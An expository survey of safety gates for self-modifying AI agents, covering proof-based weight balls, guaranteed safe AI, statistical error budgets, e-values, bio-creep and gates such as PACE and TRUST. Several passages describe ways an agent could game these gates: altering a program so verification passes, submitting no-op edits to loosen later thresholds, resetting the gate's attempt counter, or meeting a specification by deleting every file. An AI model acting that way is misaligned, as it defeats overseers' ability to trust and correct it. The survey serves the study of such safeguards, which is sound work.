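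Scrivens reports that the gate accepted 35.2 per cent of the safe changes. This matches the share of safe changes in the test that were inside the ball, which was 50 of 142. With 100 inside and the same 92 outside, the figure would have been 52 per cent, so it is a poor measure of how many useful updates the gate would accept. The 50 successes also do not establish that every change inside the ball is safe, because if 5 per cent were unsafe, a sample of 50 would still include no unsafe changes about one time in 13.

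An estimated constant is not a proof because the steepest direction may be one that nobody tried. Suppose perplexity rises steeply in one direction and not at all in the others. In 147,456 dimensions, a random direction typically has only about 1/384 of its length along the steep one. A hundred random trials would probably measure only a small fraction of the true slope, and multiplying the result by five would not make up the difference. A self-improving system also doesn't move at random, because training favours directions that change the model's behaviour. The robot arm's failures show that this danger exists even with 496 parameters.

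Scrivens also derives a formula for L in transformers, the kind of network behind language models. By this formula, 3.5 training steps fit in the ball for a network shaped like GPT-2, and 2.3 for one shaped like a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. These figures are too high because they leave out how much later layers can amplify a change in an earlier one, which the full derivation includes. If each of the last 11 layers of GPT-2 could double a change, L for the first layer would be 2,048 times larger. Scrivens acknowledges that calculating valid constants for language models is still an open problem.

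The Qwen experiment also depended on an easy test. When Scrivens repeated it with 50 prompts instead of 10, the model failed 20 of its 49 full checks, and the final model was unsafe by the test's standard. The other 151 updates were accepted without running the prompts because they stayed inside the ball, so nobody knows how many would have failed. If safety means passing every prompt, a tiny update can turn a pass into a failure, so no Lipschitz constant can bound the change.

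### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a general programme for such proofs, called guaranteed safe AI. It requires a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings (the world model), a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification in the world model. Scrivens's robot has a small-scale version of each: a simulator, a rule against collisions, and the ball argument.

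Dalrymple and colleagues identified the labour of writing formal models, specifications and proofs by hand as a bottleneck. Moon and Varshney use language models to write all three for an agent framework, and Dafny checks the result. This is progress, but on a part of the problem where the world model is simple, because engineers designed the actions and records that make up the framework's world and can describe them exactly.

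Critics object that nobody can fully define harm to people or fully model the world. Suppose the coding agent works for a hospital and is about to delete some old files. To prove that this will harm no patient, it would need a definition of harm and a complete model of how doctors might use those files years later.

Supporters can reply that neither the world model nor the specification has to be complete. A world model is good enough if it includes everything that might happen, even if it also includes much that never will. The empty procedure that stands in for the AI in Moon and Varshney's proof is a model of this kind, since it allows every possible action. A specification can forbid harmless actions along with harmful ones, for example by banning the deletion of any patient record. If events depart from the model, a simple backup controller can take over.

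This reply works when a cautious rule still allows enough useful work. The hospital's agent, for example, can repair software without ever deleting a record. But if its job is to advise doctors on treatment, any rule simple enough to verify will either permit some harmful advice or forbid much of the useful advice. The programme's prospects therefore depend on how much of the work people want from advanced AI can be done under cautious rules that can be verified.

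### What changes when proofs are cheap?

AI systems now write computer-checked proofs of major theorems. In *Prediction* (December 2025), Kleppmann expected AI to bring formal verification into mainstream software, because a checker rejects every invalid proof, so it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense. A skilled prover avoids much of the computation that the Gödel machine's blind search requires. An agent that edits its harness ten times a day could attach a proof to every edit. However, Löb's theorem still applies to a better prover, and the prover can't prove that a set of weights is safe if nobody can state what "safe" means.

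Somebody has to write a specification for a new tool before anyone can prove that the tool meets it. Famous theorems usually didn't need this step, because mathematicians had agreed on the statement long before anyone proved it. Kleppmann expects writing specifications to become the main challenge, though it is far easier than writing proofs by hand.

The specification is also easy to get wrong. Meijer's *Guardians of the Agents* gives the example of an agent that has to delete the files foo.txt and bar.txt. The obvious specification is that neither file exists afterwards. A plan that deletes every text file meets this specification, and is shorter than one that deletes the two files separately. The specification also has to state that all other files remain.

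Better provers make such gaps more dangerous, because an agent that can prove more plans correct has more ways to satisfy a specification without doing what was intended. Banerjee and colleagues cite agents that were supposed to help verify a program and instead changed it slightly so that it would pass. A proof that the altered program was correct would have been valid, but it would not have shown that the original program was correct.

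AI can help to write specifications too, but a model that has seen the code may just restate what the code does, in which case the code will pass even if it is wrong. Moon and Varshney restrict the information available to the step that writes the safety properties, and automatically reject specifications that are trivially true or don't distinguish good code from bad. These checks would catch an empty specification, but the problem with Meijer's first attempt was that the user had never thought to say that the other files mattered.

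## How do statistical tests bound the risk of a series of changes?

Nobody can prove that new weights make an agent better at its work, so a gate has to test them. A test of one change can limit the probability of a false acceptance to 5 per cent. But a self-modifying agent makes many changes, and its designers need a limit that covers all of them.

### Why a 5 per cent test for each change is not enough

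Suppose the coding agent proposes only changes that make no difference, and its gate accepts each with a probability of exactly 5 per cent. If the tests are independent, the gate rejects all of the first n changes with probability 0.95ⁿ. This is 49 per cent for 14 changes, so the gate has probably accepted at least one by then, and 0.6 per cent for 100 changes.

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) describes an early gate in which this problem arose. The gate was designed for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards how to act. The user chooses a minimum performance and an error probability δ. The algorithm uses a fifth of the recorded data to find a better policy (a rule for choosing actions) and the rest for a single test of that policy. If the policy fails, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found". The test data are kept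 separate because a search that tested two policies on the same data could err with probability as high as 2δ, and a longer search would err more often.

When the algorithm runs repeatedly, δ limits the probability of error in each round. Thomas and colleagues wrote that the probability of ever accepting a policy below the minimum over k rounds was at most 2δ. Thomas (2017) corrected this limit to kδ in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*. With δ = 0.05, the corrected limit reaches 100 per cent after 20 rounds.

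Reusing test data makes the problem worse. Suppose the coding agent has a true success rate of 50 per cent, and its gate always uses the same 40 tasks. None of the agent's changes affects the true rate, but each one alters which of the 40 tasks it solves. Out of 100 candidates, the best will typically solve about 28. If the agent keeps that one, its test score is 70 per cent, but its true success rate is still 50 per cent. Testing on new tasks would reveal this, but retesting on the same 40 would keep giving the inflated score.

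According to *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026), most self-improving agents keep any change that raises the score on a small, reused test set. ZayxShawn, an independent researcher, tried this rule on small language models that solved school mathematics problems while another model proposed edits to their prompts. The rule used 40 problems, and ZayxShawn audited its decisions on a separate set of 120. The models' answers varied randomly, and no large improvement was available. The rule still adopted 13 to 21 edits per run, and 72 to 100 per cent of these showed no improvement in the audit. The smallest model lost 4.9 percentage points of accuracy.

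### Dividing an error budget

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *SGM*, proposed a remedy called the Statistical Gödel Machine, which they have since revised heavily. It replaces the proof in Schmidhuber's design with statistical evidence, and it has an error budget δ for the whole series of changes. Each attempt to adopt a change has four steps:

1. Freeze the candidate, the incumbent and the rules of the test.
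2. Reserve part of the error budget, which the gate doesn't refund if the candidate fails.
3. Run both versions on the same freshly drawn tasks and compare the results task by task.
4. Adopt the candidate only if the evidence is strong enough for the reserved part of the budget. Otherwise keep the incumbent.

A quick screening test can discard weak candidates before the full test. Screening uses none of the risk budget, because candidates that pass it must still pass the full test.

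The proof that the budget holds is short. Let Aₖ be the event that the gate adopts a candidate that is no improvement on its kth attempt, and let αₖ be the part of the budget reserved for that attempt. The test ensures that Aₖ has a probability of at most αₖ, whatever happened earlier. Then

P(A₁ or A₂ or A₃ or …) ≤ P(A₁) + P(A₂) + P(A₃) + … ≤ α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + … ≤ δ

The first step uses the union bound. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, even if the events influence one another. They do here, because the agent designs each candidate using earlier results. The last step depends only on how the gate divides the budget.

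For an unlimited number of attempts, the parts have to shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. Wu and colleagues use

αₖ = δ / [k(k + 1)] = δ × [1/k − 1/(k + 1)]

When we add these up, each subtracted fraction cancels the next one added. The first n parts therefore come to δ × [1 − 1/(n + 1)], which is always less than δ. If the designers know there will be at most 100 attempts, they can give each one δ/100 instead. That is less than each of the first nine attempts gets under the schedule, and more than each later attempt gets.

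With δ = 0.05, the gate has at least a 95 per cent chance of never adopting a change that fails to improve the agent. If the score keeps the same meaning throughout, there is therefore at least a 95 per cent chance that each version has a higher true score than the one before.

### Betting on the candidate

The gate needs a measure of evidence for each attempt, and Wu and colleagues recommend e-values when the gate may check the results repeatedly. An e-value is a nonnegative quantity with an expected value of at most 1 if the candidate is no better.

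A statistical test can measure the evidence for a candidate version as a gambler's fortune. The gambler starts with 1 and ignores the tasks on which the candidate and the current version both succeed or both fail. On each remaining task, the gambler bets half the current fortune that the candidate is the version that succeeded. A win multiplies the fortune by 1.5 and a loss multiplies it by 0.5. If the candidate is no better than the current version, the gambler wins each bet with probability at most ½, so the expected multiplier is at most ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.5 = 1. The fortune is then not expected to grow, so a large fortune is evidence that the candidate is better.

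If the candidate is no better, the probability that the fortune ever reaches 40 is at most 1/40, by a theorem the mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939. To see why, suppose the gambler stops playing on reaching 40. Stopping can't turn a fair game into a profitable one, so the average fortune at any later time is still at most 1. The gambler holds at least 40 in every game that has reached 40, so at most one game in 40 can have done so.

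A gate that uses e-values can therefore check the results after every task and accept the candidate as soon as the fortune reaches 1/αₖ. An ordinary 5 per cent test doesn't permit this, because a gate that repeated the test after every task until the result was positive would eventually accept a candidate exactly as good as the incumbent.

With an error budget of 0.05, the requirements are as follows.

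| Attempt | Part of the budget | Required e-value | Straight wins needed when betting half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 40 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.0083 | 120 | 12 |
| 3 | 0.0042 | 240 | 14 |
| 10 | 0.00045 | 2,200 | 19 |
| 100 | 0.000005 | 202,000 | 31 |

The required e-value rises steeply, but the number of wins needed rises slowly because each win multiplies the fortune. Real candidates lose some comparisons, so they need many more tasks than the last column lists.

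A test that can be stopped at any time requires stronger evidence than an ordinary one. In the earlier example, the candidate won 15 of 20 comparisons, which was enough for an ordinary 5 per cent test. In the betting game, those results leave a fortune of 1.5¹⁵ × 0.5⁵, or about 13.7. A single test at the 5 per cent level requires a fortune of 20, which the candidate would have reached during the game only if enough of its wins had come early.

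The 2025 version of the Statistical Gödel Machine applied e-values incorrectly. It carried the e-value over from one candidate to the next and required it to reach 1/δ for every acceptance. A real improvement could raise the e-value to this threshold, and a worthless candidate tested next would then start with enough evidence to pass. The revised version resets the e-value to 1 for each candidate.

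### How the gate performed

Wu and colleagues first tested the gate on a problem small enough to calculate the true quality of every version. A program approximates 36 integrals, and it can change only by switching between seven settings for how finely it divides the interval. Its score is the share of integrals it approximates to within 0.001. The researchers ran each rule 2,000 times.

| Rule | Runs with a false acceptance (improvement) | Average final score | Paired comparisons per run |
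|---|---|---|---|
| Reject every change | None | 47.2% | 0 |
| Screening only | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Screening, then a separate test at a fixed level | None | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Screening, then a test under the error budget | None | 77.7% | 2,848 |

The full gate needed 8.9 times as many comparisons as screening alone. It raised the final score by about two points and prevented all the false acceptances, though with no errors in 2,000 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.2 per cent. But testing each change separately did just as well with slightly fewer comparisons. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a second test on fresh data helps, but it provides no evidence that sharing a budget across attempts does. When Wu and colleagues required the integrals to be accurate to within 0.0001, even screening alone made no false acceptances.

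In a second experiment, with 40 randomly generated changes per run, separate tests led to a false acceptance in 3.4 to 4 per cent of runs, depending on the setting, compared with 0.15 to 0.2 per cent under the budget. Nearly all the mistakes that the budget prevented were acceptances of changes with no effect, which did no harm. The budget also kept some real improvements from being accepted.

With separate tests, fewer than 5 per cent of runs contained a false acceptance, because there were few chances for one to occur. On average, a run contained 12 changes with no effect, of which about four passed the screening. The test accepted about one in a hundred of those four. If false acceptances continued at this rate for 400 changes, up to a third of runs would contain at least one, while the budget would still limit this share to 5 per cent.

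Wu and colleagues also ran the complete procedure on a neural network that learned to sort photographs into the 100 categories of ImageNet-100. At each of two steps, they made three copies of the incumbent and trained them further with different learning rates, which control how much each training update changes the weights. The copy that did best on a development set became the candidate. The gate then compared the candidate with the incumbent on 25,000 random draws from a separate pool of 49,968 images.

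At the first step, only the candidate was right on 3,941 draws and only the incumbent on 954. This lead was far larger than the test required at the 0.025 level, so the gate adopted the candidate. The second candidate, a further-trained copy of the new incumbent, gained 0.4 points on the development set. But on the 25,000 draws it won 401 comparisons and lost 405, so the gate rejected it. On a third set of images, the first change raised accuracy from 65.4 to 77.4 per cent, while the rejected candidate was only 0.04 points better than the incumbent. About 3.4 of the 12 points gained came from longer training alone, since a copy trained for longer at the unchanged learning rate improved by that much.

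This run shows that the procedure works on a real network, but two decisions are too few to show whether the error limit holds over a long series. A plain 5 per cent test would have led to the same decisions. The 2025 version reported a certified gain of 5.5 points on CIFAR-100, another set of images. In the revision, Wu and colleagues say that this figure used a different baseline and that the matched comparison gives 1.5 points. They also no longer count the reported gains on two other problems as certified.

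### Decline by permitted steps

A system can get worse without any false acceptance if its gate allows small losses. Researchers who study drug trials call this bio-creep. If each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last, a series of successful trials can end with a drug much worse than the first.

In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019), Feng, Emerson and Simon found the same danger in medical software. The US Food and Drug Administration had approved learning software only in a fixed form, but in 2019 it proposed letting manufacturers make updates under a procedure agreed in advance. Feng and colleagues simulated such procedures for a diagnostic program scored on sensitivity, the share of sick patients it identifies, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. An update was acceptable if it improved one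 score and lowered the other by no more than 5 points.

Each update the simulated manufacturer proposed lowered either sensitivity or specificity by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating which one fell. Each update was acceptable on its own, but every two consecutive updates lowered both scores by 1.25 points. When the gate compared each update only with the latest approved version, sensitivity fell from 78.8 to 71.5 per cent and specificity from 78.7 to 71.9 per cent. When an update had to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far, both scores stayed within about a point of their starting values.

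Comparing each update only with the original version protects the starting performance but not the gains made since. In another simulation, the proposed versions improved at first and then alternately declined and improved. A gate that compared them with the original approved nearly half of these versions and ended with a sensitivity of 74.9 per cent, compared with 79.9 per cent for the stricter gate. A fixed minimum, like the one in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, has the same limitation.

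The Statistical Gödel Machine avoids bio-creep by requiring each new version to be strictly better than the current one on a single score. Anything the score leaves out can still get worse with every change.

### Gates for language-model agents

PACE, the gate that ZayxShawn proposes, uses the betting game described above and requires an e-value of 20 for every candidate. In one experiment, ZayxShawn planted a harmful instruction in the agent's prompt, so that removing it was a large and known improvement. Under the usual rule, the agent adopted three or more edits per run on average, and 30 to 42 per cent of them were not improvements. Under PACE, it removed the instruction in all five runs and adopted no other edits. PACE also needed about 18 per cent fewer evaluations with one of the models because it could stop early.

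PACE limits the chance of a false acceptance for each candidate but not for the whole run, so 100 worthless candidates could lead to five false acceptances on average. It also keeps reusing the same 40 problems. ZayxShawn acknowledges that the theorem doesn't cover how this reuse affects later candidates and relies on the experiments to show that the effect is small. The experiments are short and use small models, so they don't show what would happen after thousands of edits.

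Some agents propose several candidates at once. A gate that tested eight of them separately at the 5 per cent level would have up to a 40 per cent chance of accepting a worthless one. In *Pay Once, Certify Every Round*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) divide the permitted error among the rounds, and within each round among the candidates. Their gate goes through a fixed set of tasks in random order, runs the incumbent only once on each task, and stops when it has either identified a candidate with the required improvement or concluded that there is none.

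Wang and colleagues recorded six series of eight rounds in which a language model rewrote its own prompt. Testing every version on every task would have taken 27,000 runs per round. Their gate needed 19.4 per cent of those runs on average and gave no wrong verdict in 384 replays. They also tried a simple gate that accepts the first candidate to beat the incumbent on three tasks without doing worse on a few control tasks. It accepted a candidate that fell short of the required improvement in 57.8 per cent of the replays. This rate rose to 77.1 per cent when the gate used 30 tasks instead of three, probably because three tasks often produce a tie, which this gate rejects.

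The random order is essential. On another benchmark, a fixed order led to wrong verdicts in 20.8 per cent of cases. The guarantee covers only the fixed set of tasks, so Wang and colleagues checked the final prompts on 500 new mathematics problems, where these prompts scored 4.9 points higher on average than the initial ones.

Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, builds on the Statistical Gödel Machine in SEA, a larger system developed at the bank JPMorgan Chase. Sengupta is concerned that a self-modifying agent influences the data that the gate uses to evaluate it. For example, if a coding agent becomes faster, its users may give it harder jobs, so that the earlier test tasks no longer represent its work. SEA's gate therefore subtracts a penalty from the measured improvement. The penalty grows with the difference between the two versions' rewards and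 with an estimate of how strongly changes to the agent affect its data.

Sengupta acknowledges that nobody has proved this combination safe when the agent generates its own candidates and data. The penalty is reliable only if the estimate is, and designers may have no way of knowing whether it is. As Sengupta points out, a failed assumption removes the guarantee but doesn't show that the system will fail. Sengupta left this gate out of the live coding runs to save time, so the improvement in those runs, from 29 to 34 solved tasks out of 52 with the best model, is no evidence about the gate. SEA's acceptance rule also includes a tolerance for small losses, and any tolerance above zero would allow bio-creep.

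The union bound can still hold when the proposer learns from earlier verdicts. The gate freezes each candidate before it draws the test tasks, so the proposer can't fit the candidate to those tasks. The bound fails if the tasks stop representing the agent's work.

### What the bound assumes

The score must measure the same thing throughout the series. If the designers reward speed in the first year and accuracy in the second, the agent may lose in the second year the speed it gained in the first, even though every decision was correct by the score used at the time.

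The test data must be fresh and represent the agent's later work. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that earlier methods for limiting errors over a series of updates require data from the same distribution throughout. Feng and colleagues simulated a case in which the better of two versions changed over time. Their strict approval rule accepted updates that looked good only temporarily. Final sensitivity was 63 per cent, compared with 77 per cent for a program that never changed.

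Wu and colleagues prove that a gate can keep drawing fresh test data from one large pool of tasks if it freezes each candidate first and then draws tasks at random, with replacement. This holds even if the proposer knows every earlier result. But the bound then applies only to performance on the pool. By that standard, an agent that had memorised the answers to every task in the pool would be a real improvement, and the gate would be right to accept it.

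The agent must also be unable to alter the protected layer. If it could reset the attempt number to 1 after every test, each new candidate would be tested at the 0.025 level again, and the errors would add up as they do with separate tests. Legitimate changes to the protected layer need a separate guarantee.

Even when all these assumptions hold, the result is weaker than Schmidhuber's theorem in one respect, because the statistical gate does not account for how a change affects later rewrites. It compares only current scores, so it may adopt a version that is better at current tasks but worse at finding further improvements.

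More seriously, the bound applies only to the average score, so it doesn't limit the probability of a catastrophe. Suppose the incumbent solves 80 per cent of its jobs and never destroys a database, while the candidate solves 85 per cent and destroys a database in one of every 10,000 jobs. If the score counts a destroyed database as one failed job, the candidate has the higher average score, and adopting it doesn't count as a false acceptance.

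## How much improvement does a strict risk limit allow?

An error budget limits how often an agent adopts bad changes, but a gate that rejects every change stays within any budget. A strict limit requires designers to run more tests and causes the agent to miss some good changes. Scrivens proves that, for a large class of safety gates, keeping risk bounded forces improvement to stop.

### What it costs to recognise a small gain

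In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, the 2026 revision of their paper on the gate with a shared error budget, Wu and colleagues give a number of paired tests that is always enough. Let μ be the candidate's true lead over the incumbent, α the part of the budget reserved for this attempt, and β the permitted chance of missing a real improvement. The gate runs n paired tests, subtracts an allowance of √(2 ln(1/α)/n) from the measured lead, and accepts if the result is above 0. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of bounded measurements is likely to stray from its true value. By this inequality, the measured lead falls short of μ by more than √(2 ln(1/β)/n) with probability at most β. The gate therefore has a good enough chance of accepting if μ is larger than both allowances together, which means

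n > (2/μ²) × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))²

Suppose a candidate raises the coding agent's success rate by two percentage points, and the designers want a 90 per cent chance of accepting it under a total budget of 5 per cent. On the first attempt, α is 0.025 and the gate needs about 59,000 paired tests. On the tenth, α is about 0.00045 and the gate needs about 92,000. On the millionth, the gate would need about 249,000.

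Under the formula, halving the gain quadruples the number of tests needed, while tightening the risk limit increases it only logarithmically. A candidate that is better by one point needs 236,000 tests on the first attempt, almost as many as a candidate that is better by two points needs on the millionth.

This test needs more data than necessary because it assumes only that each paired difference lies between −1 and 1. If the two versions get the same result on 90 per cent of tasks and the candidate wins 60 per cent of the rest, its lead is again two points. A test that counts only the disagreements then needs roughly 2,600 pairs on the first attempt and 5,200 on the tenth. That is still a lot when each task may take an agent an hour.

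With fewer tests, the gate misses most small improvements. Wu and colleagues calculated how often it would accept a candidate that wins 55 per cent of its comparisons, using at most 512 comparisons. At a fixed level of 5 per cent, their betting test accepts this candidate 28.7 per cent of the time. On the tenth attempt under the shared budget, the rate is 4.6 per cent, and no test could exceed 14.6 per cent. In simulated runs where no improvement was larger than this candidate's, the shared budget cut the average number of real improvements adopted from 1.30 to 0.32. When the largest improvements were two and a half times as big, the average fell only from 5.36 to 5.03.

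Fresh tasks may also run out. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) describes REUSE, a gate that keeps the strict limit over the whole run while testing every candidate on the same benchmark. The proposer receives only the gate's decision to accept or reject a candidate, not the candidate's score. Only a limited number of histories could therefore have led to the current comparison, and the gate divides the allowed risk among all of them. If each round offers four candidates and the gate has adopted two changes in nine rounds, there are 36 ways to choose the rounds and 16 ways to choose the winners, which makes 576 histories. The required evidence grows only with the logarithm of the number of histories. But the agent does not get the detailed scores that would help it design the next candidate.

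### Must a cautious system stop improving?

Scrivens considers a gate that measures each proposed change and accepts or rejects it based on the measurements. Let δₙ be the probability that the gate accepts the nth change if that change is unsafe, and aₙ the probability that it accepts the change if it is safe. The designers want the sum of all the δₙ to be finite, so that the total risk is bounded, and the sum of all the aₙ to be infinite, so that the gate never stops accepting safe changes.

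The two sums are connected because safe and unsafe changes can produce the same measurements. Let p(x) be the probability density of the measurements x for safe changes, q(x) the density for unsafe ones, and A the set of measurements that the gate accepts. Then δ is the integral of q over A, and a is the integral of p over A. We can write p as (p/q) × q and apply Hölder's inequality, which bounds the integral of a product. For any number s above 1, this gives

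a ≤ [∫ (p/q)ˢ q dx]^(1/s) × δ^(1 − 1/s)

The first factor depends on how much the two kinds of change overlap and is the same whatever rule the gate uses. So if a gate makes δ very small, *a* must also be small.

For example, suppose the measurement is a single score that follows a bell curve, and safe changes score one standard deviation higher on average than unsafe ones, a distance Scrivens calls the separation. With s = 3, the constant is about 2.72, so aₙ ≤ 2.72 × δₙ^(2/3). If the gate uses the earlier schedule, δₙ = 0.05/[n(n + 1)], these limits add up to less than 1.4. Even if every proposed change were safe, the gate would accept fewer than 1.4 of them on average over an unlimited series.

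The theorem covers schedules in which δₙ shrinks at least as fast as 1/nᵖ for some p above 1. If δₙ shrinks more slowly, for instance as 1/[n(ln n)²], the total risk is still finite but improvement may go on forever. Scrivens therefore adds a ceiling for finite series that holds however the designers divide the risk. For N changes, a total risk of B and a separation of Δ, the expected number of acceptances is at most

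N × Φ(Φ⁻¹(B/N) + Δ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Take a million changes, a total risk of 1 and a separation of 1. The best division gives every change a risk of one in a million. Unsafe changes exceed their own average by 4.75 standard deviations about once in a million times, so the gate must set its threshold there. The threshold is then 3.75 standard deviations above the average for safe changes, which exceed it 87 times in a million. The gate accepts at most about 87 changes, compared with 33 if the series had only 10,000.

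A total risk of 1 is also high. If all one million changes were unsafe, the gate would have a 63 per cent chance of accepting at least one. With a total risk of 0.05, the ceiling falls to about 8.

The calculation is correct, but it assumes a fixed amount of information for each decision. If the gate averages 25 independent measurements of each change, the separation rises from 1 to 5, and the same formula allows about 597,000 acceptances instead of 87. On three test systems, Scrivens measured separations between 0.059 and 0.091, for which the ceiling is below two acceptances in a million because the measurements barely distinguish safe changes from unsafe ones.

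Scrivens contrasts the 87 acceptances with about 500,000 for a gate that relies on proof. The larger figure assumes that the proof gate accepts half of all changes, however long the series. But the share of changes that stay inside the ball of safe weights depends on their size, and falls almost to zero when they are large compared with the ball. All the weights inside a ball are also close to the same starting point, so even a million acceptances may not add up to much improvement.

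The theorem does not separate proof from classification, contrary to what Scrivens concludes, because the ball gate is itself a simple classifier. It measures a change's distance from the safe starting point and accepts any change below a threshold. The theorem does not apply to the ball gate because no unsafe change lies within that threshold, which makes the assumption of overlap false for this measurement. The theorem would also not apply to a classifier that used any other measurement with the same property.

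Wu and colleagues prove a narrower result about their own kind of gate. Suppose every set of test results is at most C times as probable for the actual candidate as for one that makes no difference. A test that accepts the latter with probability α then accepts the actual candidate with probability at most C × α. The expected number of acceptances over all attempts is therefore at most C times the error budget, so the agent will almost certainly stop adopting changes eventually.

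For tests that consist of at most N wins and losses, C is 2ᴺ, because a win can be at most twice as probable as in a fair contest. With 10 comparisons per attempt and a 5 per cent budget, the agent will adopt at most 51 changes on average. With 512 comparisons, that maximum is a 153-digit number, and Wu and colleagues point out that it does not predict what happens in practice.

Neither result applies if the gate gathers more evidence as the series goes on. In the example with a separation of 1, four measurements are enough to accept at least half of the safe changes on the first attempt under the 5 per cent budget, and 56 are enough on the millionth. A gate that increases the number in this way keeps its total risk below 5 per cent and still accepts at least half of all safe changes, however long the series runs. The measurements must be independent, however. If a change does harm only in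 conditions that no test reproduces, more tests will not reveal the harm.

### Limiting the share of bad changes instead

Most real gates have a few hundred test tasks, and with so few, a strict limit can stop improvement. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) proposes a gate called TRUST with a weaker requirement. It limits the false evolution rate, the average share of adopted changes that lower the true score by at least a tolerance ε.

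The weaker aim lets the gate become more permissive as it accepts more changes. A bad change adopted after R others is one of at least R + 1 adopted changes, so it adds at most 1/(R + 1) to the final share of bad changes. The gate can therefore test at level α and deduct only α/(R + 1) from its budget q. The deductions never total more than q, so the expected share of bad changes is at most q. With a budget of 0.30 over 30 rounds, the gate by default requires an e-value of 100 for the first acceptance and only 20 after four acceptances. Under the strict schedule with a 5 per cent budget, the thirtieth attempt requires an e-value of 18,600. A language model may shift the budget towards promising candidates, and the guarantee holds even if its choices are poor, because the gate fixes each level before the test.

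Gao and colleagues compared five gates on two question-answering benchmarks and one programming benchmark, using two language models. They did five runs of 30 rounds for each combination of benchmark and model. Each gate had 200 validation tasks, and the researchers measured the results on a separate set of 300 tasks. The table shows averages over the six combinations.

| Gate | Final gain (points) | Adopted changes that were no improvement | Largest fall during a run (points) |
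|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy: accept any higher validation score | 23.6 | 45.6% | 5.0 |
| PACE: limit the risk for each candidate | 22.4 | 1.1% | 0.01 |
| Strict limit over the whole run, Hoeffding test | 2.8 | 0% | 0 |
| Strict limit over the whole run, Bernstein test | 0 | None adopted | 0 |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.8% | 0.05 |

The two strict gates, both modelled on the Statistical Gödel Machine, accepted a total of three changes across all their runs. TRUST cut the share of accepted changes that were inferior from 45.59 to 2.78 per cent and had the highest average gain, 24.84 points.

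However, it leads the greedy gate by only 1.2 points, and the greedy gate finished higher in two of the six combinations. Other evidence on final scores is mixed. According to *TAME* (2026), Hu and Tang found that the statistical gates they tested did not beat greedy acceptance over whole runs, while a gate called SAGE did so in all 20 of its settings. The clearer benefit in the TRUST experiments was stability. With one model, the greedy gate lost an average of 8.5 points on the programming problems at some stage of the run.

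The theorem's guarantee is much weaker than the experimental results. With the settings used (ε = 0.10 and q = 0.30), it allows 30 per cent of adopted changes to lower the agent's score by ten points or more, and any number to lower it by less. The measured rate of 2.78 per cent includes every change that failed to improve the agent, and the published averages imply that such changes occurred in only two of the 30 runs. The experiments therefore don't show what happens when a gate makes as many errors as the limit allows. The theorem also assumes that reusing the validation tasks inflates scores by no more than a chosen amount, and Gao and colleagues have no method for setting that amount from data.

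A proposer could also exploit the rule by submitting edits that have no effect, such as renaming variables. These don't count as false, because they lose less than ε, and each acceptance makes later tests easier. After 19 such edits, the default level for the next change would be 20 per cent instead of 1 per cent, unless the designers had set a lower maximum. The share of bad changes would stay small because the harmless edits would increase the total number accepted.

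Whether limiting the share of harmful changes is enough depends on how much harm each one does before the agent removes it. Suppose a strict gate lets through five improvements in a year, while a weaker one lets through 18 improvements and two harmful changes. If each improvement adds g in value and each harmful change removes h, the weaker gate does better when 18g − 2h > 5g, so h must be less than 6.5g. An edit that slows the coding agent down for a day before a rollback easily meets this condition, but one that destroys a customer's only database does not, because restoring the old code won't bring back the data.

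Easy rollback therefore justifies the weaker criterion only for losses that monitoring will detect soon and that the agent can fully undo. A loss as small as two points that went undetected in 200 tests will be just as hard to detect in the next 200 real jobs. By the time it is detected, the agent may have adopted good changes that depend on the bad one, and a rollback would remove those as well.

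### A ceiling set by the rule

Some gates stop accepting changes when the agent gets close to a perfect score. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, study a gate that tries to protect tasks the agent already does well. Let Z be the share of the agent's outputs that fail, and let L be the amount that a candidate adds to the overall score by doing better on the tasks behind those failures. On the tasks that succeeded, the rule permits an average change of up to δ in either direction. In the worst case all of this change is a loss, so

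true gain ≥ L − (1 − Z) × δ

The gate accepts a candidate only if this exceeds ε, an allowance for measurement error. L can't exceed 1 − J, where J is the current score and 1 is a perfect score, so the gate can't accept any candidate once J reaches 1 − (1 − Z)δ − ε.

Suppose the score is the share of jobs the coding agent gets right, so Z is 1 − J. If δ is 5 percentage points and ε is 2, the ceiling is a success rate of 93.3 per cent. Above this, the gate would reject even a candidate that fixed every remaining failure and broke nothing, because the rule counts the permitted losses against every candidate, whether or not they occur.

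Cai and colleagues remove this ceiling with a second rule, which measures each candidate's losses on the successful tasks and subtracts only those. The gate can then validate improvements above the old ceiling, but it needs more runs as u, the distance to a perfect score, shrinks. In their example it is enough if the number of tasks and the number of runs on each task are both proportional to 1/u², apart from logarithmic factors. The total number of runs is then proportional to 1/u⁴, so halving the distance multiplies it by about 16. They also prove that in the worst case any reliable procedure must run the candidate at least Z/(10u) times on average. With a failure rate of 10 per cent and a distance of a tenth of a point, this minimum is only ten runs. The result therefore shows that the number of runs must grow as u shrinks, but gives little indication of how many are needed.

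Lack of evidence also stopped most changes in their experiment, long before any agent was near perfection. A language model proposed 288 modifications to an agent that solves data-science problems in Python. On separate tasks, between 26 and 39 per cent of the proposals from each of three methods appeared to meet the target for a useful change, although the uncertainty was wide. The gate, which had 48 validation tasks in each setting, accepted two of the 288. It rejected one modification with a measured contribution of 14.6 points because the lower end of the confidence interval was 3.8 and the gate required 5. Further runs showed, with 95 per cent confidence, that this modification raised the score on the separate tasks by at least 5.5 points, so the improvement was real but the gate had too few tests to confirm it.

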